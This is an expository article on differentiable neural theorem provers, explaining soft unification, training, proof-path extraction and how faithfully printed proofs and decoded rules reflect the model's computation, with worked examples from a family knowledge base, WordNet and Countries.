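# Proof-path explanations in differentiable neural theorem provers: what they reveal about a model's reasoning and what they hide

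## How a neural theorem prover answers a query

A neural theorem prover (NTP) is a machine-learning model that answers queries by searching for proofs in a knowledge base, a collection of facts and if-then rules. It chains rules and facts as a logic program does, but instead of requiring two names to be identical, it compares learned vectors that stand for the names and scores the match by how close the vectors are. Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced the model in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017). They wanted a system that could learn from data to fill gaps in a knowledge base, as neural networks do, while still reasoning in several steps that a person can inspect.

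Neural theorem provers appeal mainly because people can inspect the steps of their proofs. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Rocktäschel and Riedel co-wrote, calls the proving process explainable because the highest-scoring proof shows which rules and facts the model used. How far a reader can rely on this proof depends on how the model searches, scores and learns.

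In 2026 "neural theorem proving" usually means that a large language model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) uses the phrase that way. An NTP in the older sense has no such checker, but researchers still build with it. In *AGEL-Comp*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) put one inside a software agent. A language model proposes sub-goals, the NTP returns a score and a proof path for each, and the agent turns the path into actions. They describe this as a "provable guarantee" that the plan is valid in the agent's learned model of its world. Other researchers are trying to replace the matching mechanism. In *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs*, Maene and Tsamoura (2025) report results up to 42% higher with a different treatment of similarity, and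 their project page lists the original NTP among the systems they beat.

### Facts, rules and backward chaining

The fact fatherOf(ABE, HOMER) consists of a predicate, fatherOf, which names a relation, and two constants, ABE and HOMER, which name things. A rule also contains variables, here single capital letters, which can stand for any constant. Take this small knowledge base, adapted from the family that Rocktäschel and Riedel use in their own examples:

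```
F1  fatherOf(ABE, HOMER)
F2  parentOf(HOMER, BART)
F3  grandfatherOf(ABE, LISA)
R1  grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The part before it is the head of the rule and the part after it is the body. R1 means that X is a grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z who is a parent of Y.

Backward chaining, the method behind the programming language Prolog, starts from the statement to prove and works back to the facts. Suppose the goal is grandfatherOf(ABE, BART). No fact matches this goal, but the head of R1 does if X stands for ABE and Y for BART. Finding such a match is called *unification*, and the resulting list of variable bindings is a *substitution*. The prover now has two smaller goals, fatherOf(ABE, Z) and parentOf(Z, BART). F1 matches the first and binds Z to HOMER. The second then becomes parentOf(HOMER, BART), which is F2, so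 the proof is complete.

This search uses two procedures that call each other. OR tries to match a goal against every fact and rule head, since any one success is enough. AND proves the parts of a rule's body in turn, passing the variable bindings from each part to the next, since all the parts must succeed together. In *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) draw the set of all proofs as a tree with these two kinds of node, and point out that proof-based systems such as the NTP use the tree as the structure of a neural network.

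If the goal is instead grandpaOf(ABE, BART), Prolog fails immediately because no fact or rule head contains grandpaOf. Prolog cannot use the fact that "grandpa" and "grandfather" mean the same thing.

### Soft unification and the three modules

An NTP gives every predicate and every constant an embedding, a vector of numbers that training can adjust. When two symbols $a$ and $b$ meet during a proof, the model computes their similarity from the distance between their embeddings $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$:

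$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\exp(-\lVert\theta_a-\theta_b\rVert_2)$$

(The original formula also divides the distance by a constant, which Rocktäschel and Riedel set to 1.) Identical symbols have distance 0 and similarity 1. A distance of about 0.11 gives a similarity of 0.90, and a distance of about 1.6 gives 0.20. Unification that compares names this way is called *soft unification*. Variables still bind to constants exactly as they do in Prolog, without lowering the score.

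Three modules, named after the steps of backward chaining, build the network. Each takes a *proof state*, which consists of the variable bindings and score so far, and returns one or more new states. The search begins with no bindings and a score of 1.

- `unify` compares a goal with a fact or a rule head, position by position. At a variable it records a binding. At two names it computes the similarity, and the new score is the smaller of that similarity and the old score.
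- `or` runs `unify` on the goal and every fact and rule head in the knowledge base, then hands each rule's body to `and`.
- `and` fills the known bindings into the first part of the body, calls `or` to prove it, and continues with the rest of the body from each state that comes back.

A proof's score can therefore only stay level or fall as the proof grows. In an example that Rocktäschel and Riedel give, a partial proof arrives at `unify` with a score of 0.7, and no later match can lift it above 0.7, however good. The finished proof has the score of its worst match. The model's answer to the query is the score of the best finished proof:

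$$\text{score}(G)=\max_{\text{proofs }P\text{ of }G}\ \ \min_{(a,b)\text{ matched in }P}\ \text{sim}(a,b)$$

Taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" is standard in fuzzy logic, where statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Maene and De Raedt (2023) point out in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* that, because of the maximum, an NTP's score comes entirely from the single best proof. This makes NTPs unusually convenient to explain, since a probabilistic system would have to combine the proofs, and no single proof would account for its score.

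In Prolog, most branches of the search end at the first pair of names that differ. In an NTP, differing names only lower the score, so a branch fails only if the two statements have different numbers of arguments, the same rule with variables would apply twice, or the proof reaches a preset maximum depth. Rocktäschel and Riedel set this depth to 2, which by their definition allows one rule, whose body must then be proved by facts. De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, count the same proof as depth 1. Trying every branch up to the limit takes a lot of computation, and later systems search only part of the space.

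### One query, worked through

As an example, an NTP with the knowledge base above receives the query grandpaOf(ABE, BART). We assume that, after training, the similarity is 0.90 between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, 0.85 between BART and LISA, and 0.20 between every other pair of different symbols.

`or` tries the three facts first. Matching the query against F3, grandfatherOf(ABE, LISA), compares grandpaOf with grandfatherOf (0.90), ABE with itself (1) and BART with LISA (0.85). Since a fact has no body, this match is a complete proof, and its score is the smallest of the three values, 0.85. F1 and F2 also match, but poorly, and score 0.20 each.

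The model then tries R1. Matching its head, which has the predicate grandfatherOf, lowers the score to 0.90 and binds X to ABE and Y to BART. Next, `and` processes the goal fatherOf(ABE, Z). F1 matches it perfectly and binds Z to HOMER, and F2 then matches parentOf(HOMER, BART) perfectly, so the score stays at 0.90. The model tries all nine pairings of facts for the two parts of the body, and the other eight each contain a match at 0.20.

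| Proof | Matches below 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1, with F1 and F2 for its body | grandpaOf/grandfatherOf 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F3 directly | grandpaOf/grandfatherOf 0.90, BART/LISA 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The ten others | at least one at 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model outputs 0.90 and shows the first proof: Abe is Homer's father, Homer is Bart's parent, so Abe is Bart's grandpa.

The second-ranked proof is that Abe is Lisa's grandfather and Bart is a lot like Lisa, so Abe is Bart's grandpa too. This is a logical fallacy, but an NTP treats it as a proof and gives it a score of 0.85, only slightly below the sensible one. Even the top-ranked proof is not a deduction, because nothing in the knowledge base states that a grandfather is a grandpa. The model supplied that step from the positions of two vectors, and that step alone set the proof's score.

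This matters for the guarantee that Shahid and Rothe claim for their agent. An NTP's proof establishes that a goal follows from the rules and facts *if* the matched names are interchangeable. That condition is harmless when the score is 1, but below 1 it is an assumption that the model has learned rather than proved. The existence of a proof doesn't by itself show that the goal is true. The same model still finds twelve proofs of parentOf(LISA, ABE), which is plainly false in this family, and each scores 0.20.

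### Training

All the embeddings start out random. Training has to adjust them so that true statements get high-scoring proofs and false ones do not.

The obvious training examples are the known facts, but a known fact matches itself with a score of 1, and the model would learn nothing from it. So during training the procedure hides each fact while the model tries to prove it. Concretely, it sets the score of the fact's match with itself to 0, and the proof has to come from the other facts and the rules. Knowledge bases seldom list false statements, so the procedure manufactures them. It takes a known fact and replaces the first constant, the second or both with random ones, keeping the result only if the knowledge base does not contain it. In the original experiments each batch held 10 known facts and 40 of these *corrupted* ones. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

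$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{known }F}\log\,\text{score}(F)\;-\sum_{\text{corrupted }\tilde F}\log\bigl(1-\text{score}(\tilde F)\bigr)$$

In the family example, the procedure first hides F3, grandfatherOf(ABE, LISA). The best remaining proof applies R1, uses F1 for the first part of the body, and then needs parentOf(HOMER, LISA). The closest fact is F2, parentOf(HOMER, BART), so the proof has to match LISA with BART and scores 0.85. Because F3 is true, its score should be 1, and training moves the embeddings of LISA and BART closer together to raise it.

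Next, the procedure corrupts F2 by replacing BART with LISA, which gives parentOf(HOMER, LISA). The best proof again matches LISA with BART, this time against F2 itself, and scores the same 0.85. But the target is now 0, so training pushes LISA and BART apart. In *The Simpsons*, Homer is Lisa's parent, but the knowledge base doesn't include this fact. Corruption treats every absent statement as false, even though some absent statements are true when the knowledge base is incomplete.

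In both steps only two embeddings moved. This is general, and it follows from the scoring formula. The maximum passes the training signal, the gradient, to the best proof and to no other. Within that proof the minimum passes it to the worst match. As de Jong and Sha put it, one training step on a fact updates the two embeddings in the worst match of the best proof. HOMER, fatherOf and R1 all took part in proving F3, and the loss left their vectors where they were. (A small penalty on the size of all parameters aside.)

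The model can learn rules in the same way. The user supplies a *rule template* such as `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)`, in which the numbered predicates are free vectors that start with no meaning. Rocktäschel and Riedel supplied three templates and made 20 copies of each for three of their four benchmarks. Training moves the free vectors towards those of real predicates, and a person can then name each one after the real predicate nearest to it.

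This kind of learning is fragile because the whole signal goes to one match in one proof. De Jong and Sha illustrate this with a simple rule, that anyone who has a brother has a sibling. The model is given HasBrother(EMILY) and must prove HasSibling(EMILY). It could use a template rule B(x) :- A(x), once A has moved close to HasBrother and B close to HasSibling. Or it could match HasSibling directly with HasBrother, as if they were synonyms. The random initial vectors determine which proof starts with the higher score. That proof receives the update, which raises its score further. If the direct match starts ahead, the rule's vectors never get a signal from this example. De Jong and Sha call this "winner-takes-all". The model may end up predicting siblings quite well, but the proof it displays will contain no rule, only a match that treats having a sibling as nearly the same as having a brother.

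### Why the authors added a second model

Rocktäschel and Riedel encountered the same bottleneck early in training. The embeddings start out random, so the scores are mostly noise at first, and only the best proof gets a gradient. As a result, the model can take a long time to move the embeddings of similar symbols closer together and start using rules.

Rocktäschel and Riedel's remedy was to train the NTP together with ComplEx, an existing *link predictor*, which estimates which missing facts of a knowledge base are true. ComplEx doesn't construct proofs. It represents each symbol as a vector of complex numbers, which lets it model relations that hold in only one direction, such as fatherOf. To score a fact, it multiplies the vectors of the predicate and the two constants component by component, using the conjugate of the second constant's vector, then adds up the real parts and converts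 the total to a number between 0 and 1. Each training example updates all three vectors at once. The two models share one set of embeddings, and the training loss is the sum of their losses. After training, only the NTP answers queries. They call the combination NTPλ.

The benefit of joint training varied by knowledge base. The usual measure ranks each true test fact against its corrupted versions and averages one divided by the rank, so a perfect score is 1. On Kinship, which contains family terms from an Aboriginal Australian community, the plain NTP scored 0.60 and joint training raised this to 0.80, about level with ComplEx alone (0.81). On UMLS, a medical knowledge base, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.93, above ComplEx's 0.89. On Nations, joint training made no real difference (0.75 without, 0.74 with). The authors concluded that learning good embeddings from unification alone is hard.

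The proof still describes the computation at query time, since ComplEx takes no part in it. But the similarities in the proof come from embeddings that were also trained on the ComplEx objective, which doesn't use rules or proofs. If grandpaOf and grandfatherOf have a similarity of 0.90, ComplEx training may have moved their embeddings closer because the two relations often hold between the same pairs of people. The proof path would show the score but not this reason for it.

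### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual source for the distinction, calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Someone who sees the winning proof for grandpaOf(ABE, BART) will probably find it convincing, which is evidence that the proof is plausible but no evidence that it is faithful.

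An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. If R1 is removed from the knowledge base, the model answers the same query with a score of 0.85, using F3 and the similarity between Bart and Lisa. Most people would find that explanation silly, but it would correctly describe what the model computed. Conversely, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations could produce a sentence about Abe, Homer and Bart whenever the answer is yes. That sentence would be convincing, but nothing would tie it to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

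So asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness. Even a measured benefit to users does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

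NTPs seem to have an advantage in explaining their answers because the proof comes from the model itself rather than from a second model applied afterwards. The network is the tree of possible proofs, and its output is the score of the proof it displays. Marra and colleagues argue more generally that when the logic is built into a system's architecture, the designer knows where and how the network uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg reply to arguments of this form that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other explanation method. Their precedent was attention weights, the numbers by which a language model weighs the words of its input. Researchers had long read these weights as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

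They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will nearly always find some input on which it departs from the computation, and a user learns little from one counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. The grandpaOf proof already requires a judgment of degree, because it exactly identifies the winning branch and the match that set the score but leaves out a rival only 0.05 behind, which reached nearly the same answer by treating Bart as Lisa.

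## Extracting a proof path and reading it

When an NTP has finished with the query grandpaOf(ABE, BART), the winning proof state contains a score of 0.90 and the bindings X = ABE, Y = BART and Z = HOMER. These don't explain the answer because they don't identify the rule that introduced X, Y and Z, or the facts that matched its body. The extraction code has to record the rule and facts during the search. In their diagram of the network, Rocktäschel and Riedel label each proof state with the sequence of rules and facts that led to it. In this example, the label would be R1, F1, F2.

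### The procedure

1. Run the query. If the knowledge base already contains the statement, hide it first, as in training, or the "proof" will only show that somebody had entered it.
2. Among the finished proofs, find the one with the highest score, and keep its position as well as the score. Implementations score many proofs at once in large arrays, and the maximum of an array is only a number.
3. Write out the rules and facts in the order of the label, with the bindings filled in.
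4. Run `unify` again along this one path, and write down every pair of names that it compares, with their similarity.
5. Check that the smallest similarity equals the model's output. If it doesn't, the path belongs to some other proof or the extraction code has a bug.

For the grandpaOf query, this gives six comparisons:

| Step | New bindings | Names compared |
|---|---|---|
| Query against the head of R1 | X = ABE, Y = BART | grandpaOf/grandfatherOf 0.90 |
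| fatherOf(ABE, Z) against F1 | Z = HOMER | fatherOf/fatherOf 1, ABE/ABE 1 |
| parentOf(HOMER, BART) against F2 | none | parentOf/parentOf 1, HOMER/HOMER 1, BART/BART 1 |

A rule learned from a template is printed with the names of the nearest known predicates, but the similarities in step 4 should still come from the learned vectors.

A reader who skips step 4 loses information, as some published proofs show. The step is easy to skip because the rule and the two facts already look like a complete argument.

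### Two proofs that Congo is part of Africa

Minervini and colleagues printed several proofs from their Greedy NTP, a faster version of the model that examines only the most promising branches. They had trained it on WN18, a part of the English lexical database WordNet with 40,943 word senses, 18 relations and 151,442 facts. The queries are true statements that they had held back for validation. (WordNet numbers the senses of each word, and the table below leaves the numbers out.)

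| Query | Score | Rule | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| part_of(CONGO, AFRICA) | 0.995 | part_of(X, Y) :- has_part(Y, X) | has_part(AFRICA, CONGO) |
| part_of(CONGO, AFRICA) | 0.787 | part_of(X, Y) :- instance_hyponym(Y, X) | instance_hyponym(AFRICAN_COUNTRY, CONGO) |
| hyponym(EXTINGUISH, DECOUPLE) | 0.987 | hyponym(X, Y) :- hypernym(Y, X) | hypernym(DECOUPLE, EXTINGUISH) |
| has_part(TEXAS, ODESSA) | 0.961 | has_part(X, Y) :- part_of(Y, X) | part_of(ODESSA, TEXAS) |

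The 0.995 proof is easy to read. Its rule means that X is part of Y if Y has X as a part, which is true by definition. With X = CONGO and Y = AFRICA, the body becomes has_part(AFRICA, CONGO), which is a fact in the knowledge base. The proofs about Texas and extinguishing work the same way. In all three, the knowledge base already contained the answer, written in the other direction, and the model had learned to reverse such facts.

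The score is below 1 even though every printed name matches exactly. The constants all match themselves, so the missing 0.005 can only come from the predicates. The vectors in the head and body of this learned rule are close to those of part_of and has_part but not identical to them, so the printed rule closely approximates the one the model used. For Texas and Odessa, this difference lowered the score by 0.039.

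The 0.787 proof needs more care. An instance hyponym, in WordNet's vocabulary, is a named example of a category, so the fact means that Congo is an example of an African country. The rule, taking its printed names at face value, means that X is part of Y if X is an example of Y. That is wrong in general: Einstein is an example of a physicist and not a part of one. Filling in the bindings turns the body into instance_hyponym(AFRICA, CONGO), "Congo is an example of Africa". The proof meets this goal with the fact about AFRICAN_COUNTRY, by soft unification. Written out in full, the proof runs as follows:

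1. A thing is part of whatever it is an example of (learned rule, false).
2. Congo is an example of an African country (stored fact, true).
3. "African country" and "Africa" are interchangeable (soft match, false).
4. So Congo is part of Africa (true).

The published table shows the rule and the fact but omits the soft match in step 3. A reader who knows some geography will hardly notice, because they can reason that Congo is an African country and African countries are in Africa, so Congo is part of Africa. That argument is good, but it comes from the reader, since the printed rule has nothing to do with where African countries are. Applied strictly to the printed fact, the rule yields part_of(CONGO, AFRICAN_COUNTRY), which isn't the statement the model was asked to prove. Minervini and colleagues mention the similarity to AFRICAN_COUNTRY in their text, where they present the proof as an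 example of a "non-trivial" explanation, but someone who sees only the rule, the fact and the score would have to notice the mismatch on their own.

From the soft match, a reader can also work out which other claims the model must score highly. The same rule and fact prove part_of(CONGO, AFRICAN_COUNTRY), and here both constants match exactly. The other comparisons are unchanged, so the model must give a score of at least 0.787 to the nonsensical claim that Congo is part of the category "African country".

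The published numbers do not show which match produced the 0.787. By the minimum rule, every match in the proof scored at least that much, including AFRICA with AFRICAN_COUNTRY. The lowest could be that match or either of the two between predicates. A full list of similarities would have shown which one it was.

An NTP can easily reach a true conclusion by treating different things as the same. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later version of the survey by Marra and colleagues, has an example in which the stored fact is mother(an, bob) and the query is child(bob, an). One of the NTP's two derivations matches the query directly with the fact, treating "child" and "mother" as the same relation and Bob and An as the same person. Bob is An's child, so the conclusion is true even though both identifications are false.

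A soft match has no direction, because the distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $b$ to $a$. A model that accepts AFRICAN_COUNTRY in place of AFRICA also accepts AFRICA in place of AFRICAN_COUNTRY, with the same similarity. People tend to read a soft match as a weak implication, such as "being an African country suggests being in Africa", but "treated as the same" is a safer paraphrase. Matches in some other systems do have a direction. *NELLIE* (2022), an inference engine that works with English sentences, scores a match with a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using the stored fact as the premise and the query as the hypothesis. A reader can look at the two sentences and judge whether the inference holds.

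### Why the proof counts as faithful

There is a fairly strong argument that the displayed proof is faithful by construction. The scoring formula takes the minimum similarity within each proof and the maximum score across proofs, so the model's output equals one similarity in one proof. A person who has the displayed path and the embeddings can therefore recompute the output exactly without the other proofs. If the other eleven proofs of grandpaOf(ABE, BART) were deleted, the model would still output 0.90. If the prover instead added up the scores of its proofs, the output would depend on all of them.

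The argument is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. What the displayed path establishes is that the score is *at least* 0.90. That the score is no higher depends on all the other proofs, none of which may exceed 0.90. The reader can verify the lower bound from the printout and has to trust the search for the rest. (In a Greedy NTP, which skips many branches, the displayed proof is the best of those it examined.)

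The lower bound is enough to support a confident "yes", so the gap is harmless there, but the bound is useless for a "no". In the example, all twelve proofs of parentOf(LISA, ABE) tie at 0.20. The model rejects the statement because no better proof exists, and printing a single path cannot show that.

Explaining a ranking poses a similar problem. In link prediction, the model answers "what is Congo part of?" by ranking the candidates. A proof for AFRICA explains why AFRICA scored 0.995, but its rank above EUROPE depends just as much on the best proof the model found for EUROPE, which an explanation of the top answer doesn't include.

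### What the path leaves out

Even for a confident "yes", the path ends at the similarity of two symbols and doesn't explain it, because the similarity comes from training. *Braid* (2020), a reasoning system that builds proof graphs, handles this better. It accepts any matching function that returns the bindings and a confidence between 0 and 1. The function also returns any other information it used to decide, which Braid can include in the final explanation. An NTP's matching function computes a distance between two vectors, so it has no further reasons to return.

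The score also leaves out the contribution of every match except the weakest. A proof with one match at 0.90 and five at 1 gets the same score, 0.90, as a proof with all six matches at 0.90, although the first depends on one questionable identification and the second on six. The other matches can take any value at or above the weakest without changing the score. So the 0.90 in the grandpaOf example contains no information about Abe, Homer or Bart.

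The list from step 4 fills this gap because it includes all the similarities. It can't show how close another proof came, since that proof isn't on the path.

### Runners-up and ties

In the running example, the direct match with F3 came second, 0.05 behind the proof through R1. Suppose training had moved BART and LISA closer together, so their similarity was 0.95 instead of 0.85, with everything else unchanged.

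| Proof | Matches below 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1, with F1 and F2 for its body | grandpaOf/grandfatherOf 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F3 directly | grandpaOf/grandfatherOf 0.90, BART/LISA 0.95 | 0.90 |

The two proofs now tie exactly. In most neural networks an exact tie between two scores would be a freak event, but here the minimum makes it ordinary. Both proofs compare grandpaOf with grandfatherOf, and this is the weakest match in each. Any BART/LISA similarity from 0.90 up to 1 gives the same tie. (The F3 proof can never win outright, because it contains the one match that limits the R1 proof.)

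Rocktäschel and Riedel define the model's answer as the proof state that maximizes the score, but two proofs tie for the maximum here, so the definition doesn't determine which one the user sees. A program that keeps the first maximum it finds would print the F3 proof, since the facts come before the rule in this knowledge base. The explanation would be that Abe is Lisa's grandfather and Bart is very similar to Lisa. Moving R1 to the top of the file would change the explanation to the sensible one about Abe, Homer and Bart, without changing any number in the model.

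Both explanations pass the test from the previous argument, because each proof alone produces the output of 0.90. Faithfulness by construction guarantees that the displayed proof is sufficient for the score, but not that it is the only sufficient proof, though users will usually assume it is.

A designer could break ties by comparing the second-weakest matches. The family argument would then win, because every other match in the R1 proof scores 1, while the next match in the F3 proof scores 0.95. Most people would prefer that result, but the model itself scores the two proofs equally, so a printout that hid the tie would misrepresent the model. Printing both proofs and marking them as tied is more honest.

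Near-ties should be treated the same way. The highest-scoring proof becomes the explanation whether it leads by 0.001 or by 0.5, so the printout should also give the runner-up and its score. The runner-up should preferably come from a different rule or a direct match, because otherwise it may be the same argument with one fact exchanged. In the Congo example, the winning proof led clearly, by 0.208, but the runner-up was still more informative because it exposed a false rule the model had learned, which nobody could have guessed from the winning proof.

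### When the trace has to come from somewhere else

Extraction is fairly simple in an NTP because each proof has its own branch in the network. Logical Neural Networks (LNNs) have a different layout. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, assigned one neuron to each statement and each connective ("and", "or", "implies") in a set of logical formulas. A neuron holds two numbers, a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on how true its part of the formula is. An upward pass computes the bounds of whole formulas from their parts. A downward pass goes the other way: if "x implies y" and x are both true, it raises the lower bound of y, and if y is false, it reduces the upper bound of x. The passes alternate until the bounds stop moving. Whenever a pass produces new bounds $L'$ and $U'$, the neuron keeps the tighter value of each:

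$$L \leftarrow \max(L, L'),\qquad U \leftarrow \min(U, U')$$

This update overwrites the old number without storing where the new one came from, so y may end up with a lower bound of 1 and no record of the formula that produced it. Riegel and colleagues list it as an advantage of LNNs that people can audit the chain of inferences behind a query, but someone first has to recover that chain. In *Proof Extraction for Logical Neural Networks*, Lebese, Makondo and colleagues (2021) observe that conventional theorem provers supply a readable proof path, while neuro-symbolic networks that prove theorems do not. They propose an algorithm that traces the proof and then filters it. The network's design explains why both steps are useful. Tracing records which inference tightened which bound, and filtering shortens that record, which would otherwise be far too long because the passes sweep over every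 formula in the network, including those with no bearing on the query.

The argument for faithfulness carries over only in part to LNNs, which Lebese and colleagues describe as a special type of neural theorem prover. When several formulas apply to the same statement, an LNN typically keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, so each bound is set by a single inference. The two bounds can come from different inferences, one for the statement and one against it, and a complete explanation then needs two traces. An NTP has only proofs in favour. LNNs also score "and" differently. Riegel and colleagues use weighted sums, and in the simplest case two inputs at 0.9 give 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas an NTP's minimum would give 0.9. Every input affects the score, so a reader needs all the inputs and their weights to recompute it.

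One can also design a system that never has to reconstruct a proof. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a program for mathematical problems in which a language model only translates the problem into a short formal line. A conventional algorithm for that type of problem then computes the answer and records each step as it runs. A separate component turns the recorded steps into prose. This component has no access to the problem or to a language model, so it cannot add a step.

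One of Bruno's examples asks how many ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The language model contributes only "n=7 k=3". The explanation consists of the algorithm's steps, which are to seat the other four people in 6 ways, place the three in the gaps between them in 24 ways, and multiply to get 144.

Moxia answered 4,780 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set correctly and declined to answer the other 220. All but ten of the correct answers came with a derivation. Bruno built the algorithms with the test problems in view, so the figures measure how many types of problem the algorithms cover. Moxia can also export an answer as a theorem for Lean to check. When Bruno first ran the theorems for the test answers through Lean, seven failed, although the answers themselves were correct. Two of the theorems were false: one had lost a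 leading coefficient, and the other took a vector from the wrong place in the problem. Bruno repaired all seven before the release. The code that wrote the theorems got some of them wrong even though it used the same data as the code that computed the answers. Extraction code for an NTP can fail in the same way if it rebuilds the path after the search, so the check in step 5 is worth running on every explanation that a user will see.

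Lean checks only the derivation from the translated problem, not the translation itself. If the language model had written "k=2" instead of "k=3", Moxia would have correctly derived the answer to a different question. A soft match in an NTP's proof is like that translation, because a learned component supplies it and the later steps assume it is correct. Moxia has one learned step, at the start, and a reader can check it by comparing "n=7 k=3" with the text of the problem. An NTP can make a soft match at any comparison along the path, and the reader has only the two names and their similarity score to judge it by.

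## Putting learned rules into words and checking them against known rules

A soft match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf compares two named predicates, but a rule learned from a template contains vectors that have no names. A program has to find names for these vectors before anyone can read the rule.

### From vectors to names

Rocktäschel and Riedel do this by *decoding*, which gives each learned vector $v_i$ the name of the nearest known predicate. Their program also prints a confidence, the lowest of the similarities between the learned vectors and the predicates that replaced them:

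$$\text{confidence}=\min_i\ \max_{p\ \text{known}}\ \text{sim}(v_i,p)$$

For example, they trained an NTP on Countries, a knowledge base about where 244 countries lie and which of them share a border. One of the learned rules came out as

```
0.90  locatedIn(X, Y) :- locatedIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)
```

A rule's confidence is an upper bound on the score of any proof that uses it. The query and the facts that prove the rule's body all contain known predicates, so each learned vector has to match a known predicate, and its best possible match is the nearest one. A proof scores no higher than its worst match, so no proof through this rule can exceed 0.90, and a proof can score far less if the constants match poorly. When the printed predicates and all the constants match exactly, the proof's score equals the rule's confidence, so the Congo proof's 0.995 is also the confidence of its rule.

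The bound depends on Rocktäschel and Riedel's limit of one rule per proof. If a prover chains two learned rules, a vector in the body of one can match the vector in the head of the other. The two vectors may be identical, with a similarity of 1, even though both are far from every known predicate. The proof can then score higher than either rule's confidence, and the names printed for the two vectors mean very little.

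"Confidence" also has another meaning in research on rule learning. Cornelio and Thost's *RuDaS* (2019) uses "standard confidence" for the fraction of correct facts among those derived by a set of rules. An NTP's confidence measures only how well the printed names fit the vectors. On the medical knowledge base UMLS, Rocktäschel and Riedel's model learned that isa is transitive (if X is a Y and Y is a Z, then X is a Z) with a confidence of 0.77. That rule is true by the meaning of "is a". The model learned the same pattern for interacts_with at a higher confidence, 0.88, although two things that both interact with a third need not interact with each other.

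### What the printed name leaves out

Suppose a model has learned a rule about grandparents from the template `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)`. The vectors for #1 and #3 coincide with grandparentOf and parentOf. The vector for #2 lies on the line between fatherOf and motherOf, with a similarity of 0.80 to fatherOf and 0.78 to motherOf. Decoding prints

```
0.80  grandparentOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)
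```

The knowledge base contains fatherOf(ABE, HOMER), motherOf(MONA, HOMER) and parentOf(HOMER, BART). The learned rule gives Abe a score of 0.80 as Bart's grandparent and Mona a score of 0.78. It correctly treats fathers and mothers nearly alike, but the printed rule mentions only fathers. Applying the printed rule literally, by replacing the learned vector with the embedding of fatherOf, would raise Abe's score to 1 and lower Mona's to 0.62, the similarity between fatherOf and motherOf.

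The printed name is also unstable. If training moved the vector another 0.013 towards motherOf, both similarities would be 0.79, and any further movement that way would change the printed name to motherOf. Two training runs could give almost the same answers and print different rules. A reader couldn't detect this from the confidence, because a vector at the same distance from fatherOf, with no other predicate nearby, would also get 0.80. Printing the second-nearest predicate and its similarity would distinguish the two cases.

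In the Greedy NTP, the vectors in a rule commonly lie between the embeddings of known predicates. Minervini and colleagues tried a version that builds each vector as a weighted average of these embeddings and learns the weights, which saves parameters when there are few predicates. A program could print the weights, but the published rules show only one name in each position. The nearest name can belong to a predicate with hardly any weight. For instance, an average of fatherOf and motherOf might be closest to parentOf.

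### Sensible and implausible rules

Rocktäschel and Riedel tested their model on three versions of Countries, each hiding more of the facts about where countries lie than the last. For each version they print one learned rule, which the task needs. The model learned that locatedIn is transitive, that a country is located where its neighbour is (0.63), and that it is located where its neighbour's neighbour is (0.32). The last two are rules of thumb, since neighbours can belong to different regions, but they are reasonable guesses when nothing better is available.

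The templates explain part of this result. For the easiest version, the researchers supplied the pattern `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #2(Z, Y)`, in which both parts of the body share one vector. Countries has only two predicates, locatedIn and neighborOf, so this template can decode in four ways, one of which is the transitivity of locatedIn. With three copies of the template, choosing predicates at random would produce the right rule at least once in 58% of runs. The confidence of 0.90 is better evidence of learning than the decoded predicate names, because random vectors would seldom lie so close to a predicate.

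The rules that Minervini and colleagues print for Countries also include the transitivity of locatedIn. Below it stands this rule:

```
neighborOf(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)
```

From the facts that France borders Germany and Germany is in Europe, the rule concludes that France borders Europe. In this knowledge base, only countries have neighbours, and countries are located only in regions and subregions, so the rule, applied strictly, never derives a fact that the knowledge base could contain. It could help to prove a true fact only if soft matching then treated a region as a country. The list gives no confidences, and decoding prints a name whether training shaped the rule or left it close to its random starting point, so a reader can't tell which happened. The benchmark is unlikely to expose the rule's flaw, because every test query is about where a country is located.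 On those queries, the Greedy NTP scored up to 100 out of 100.

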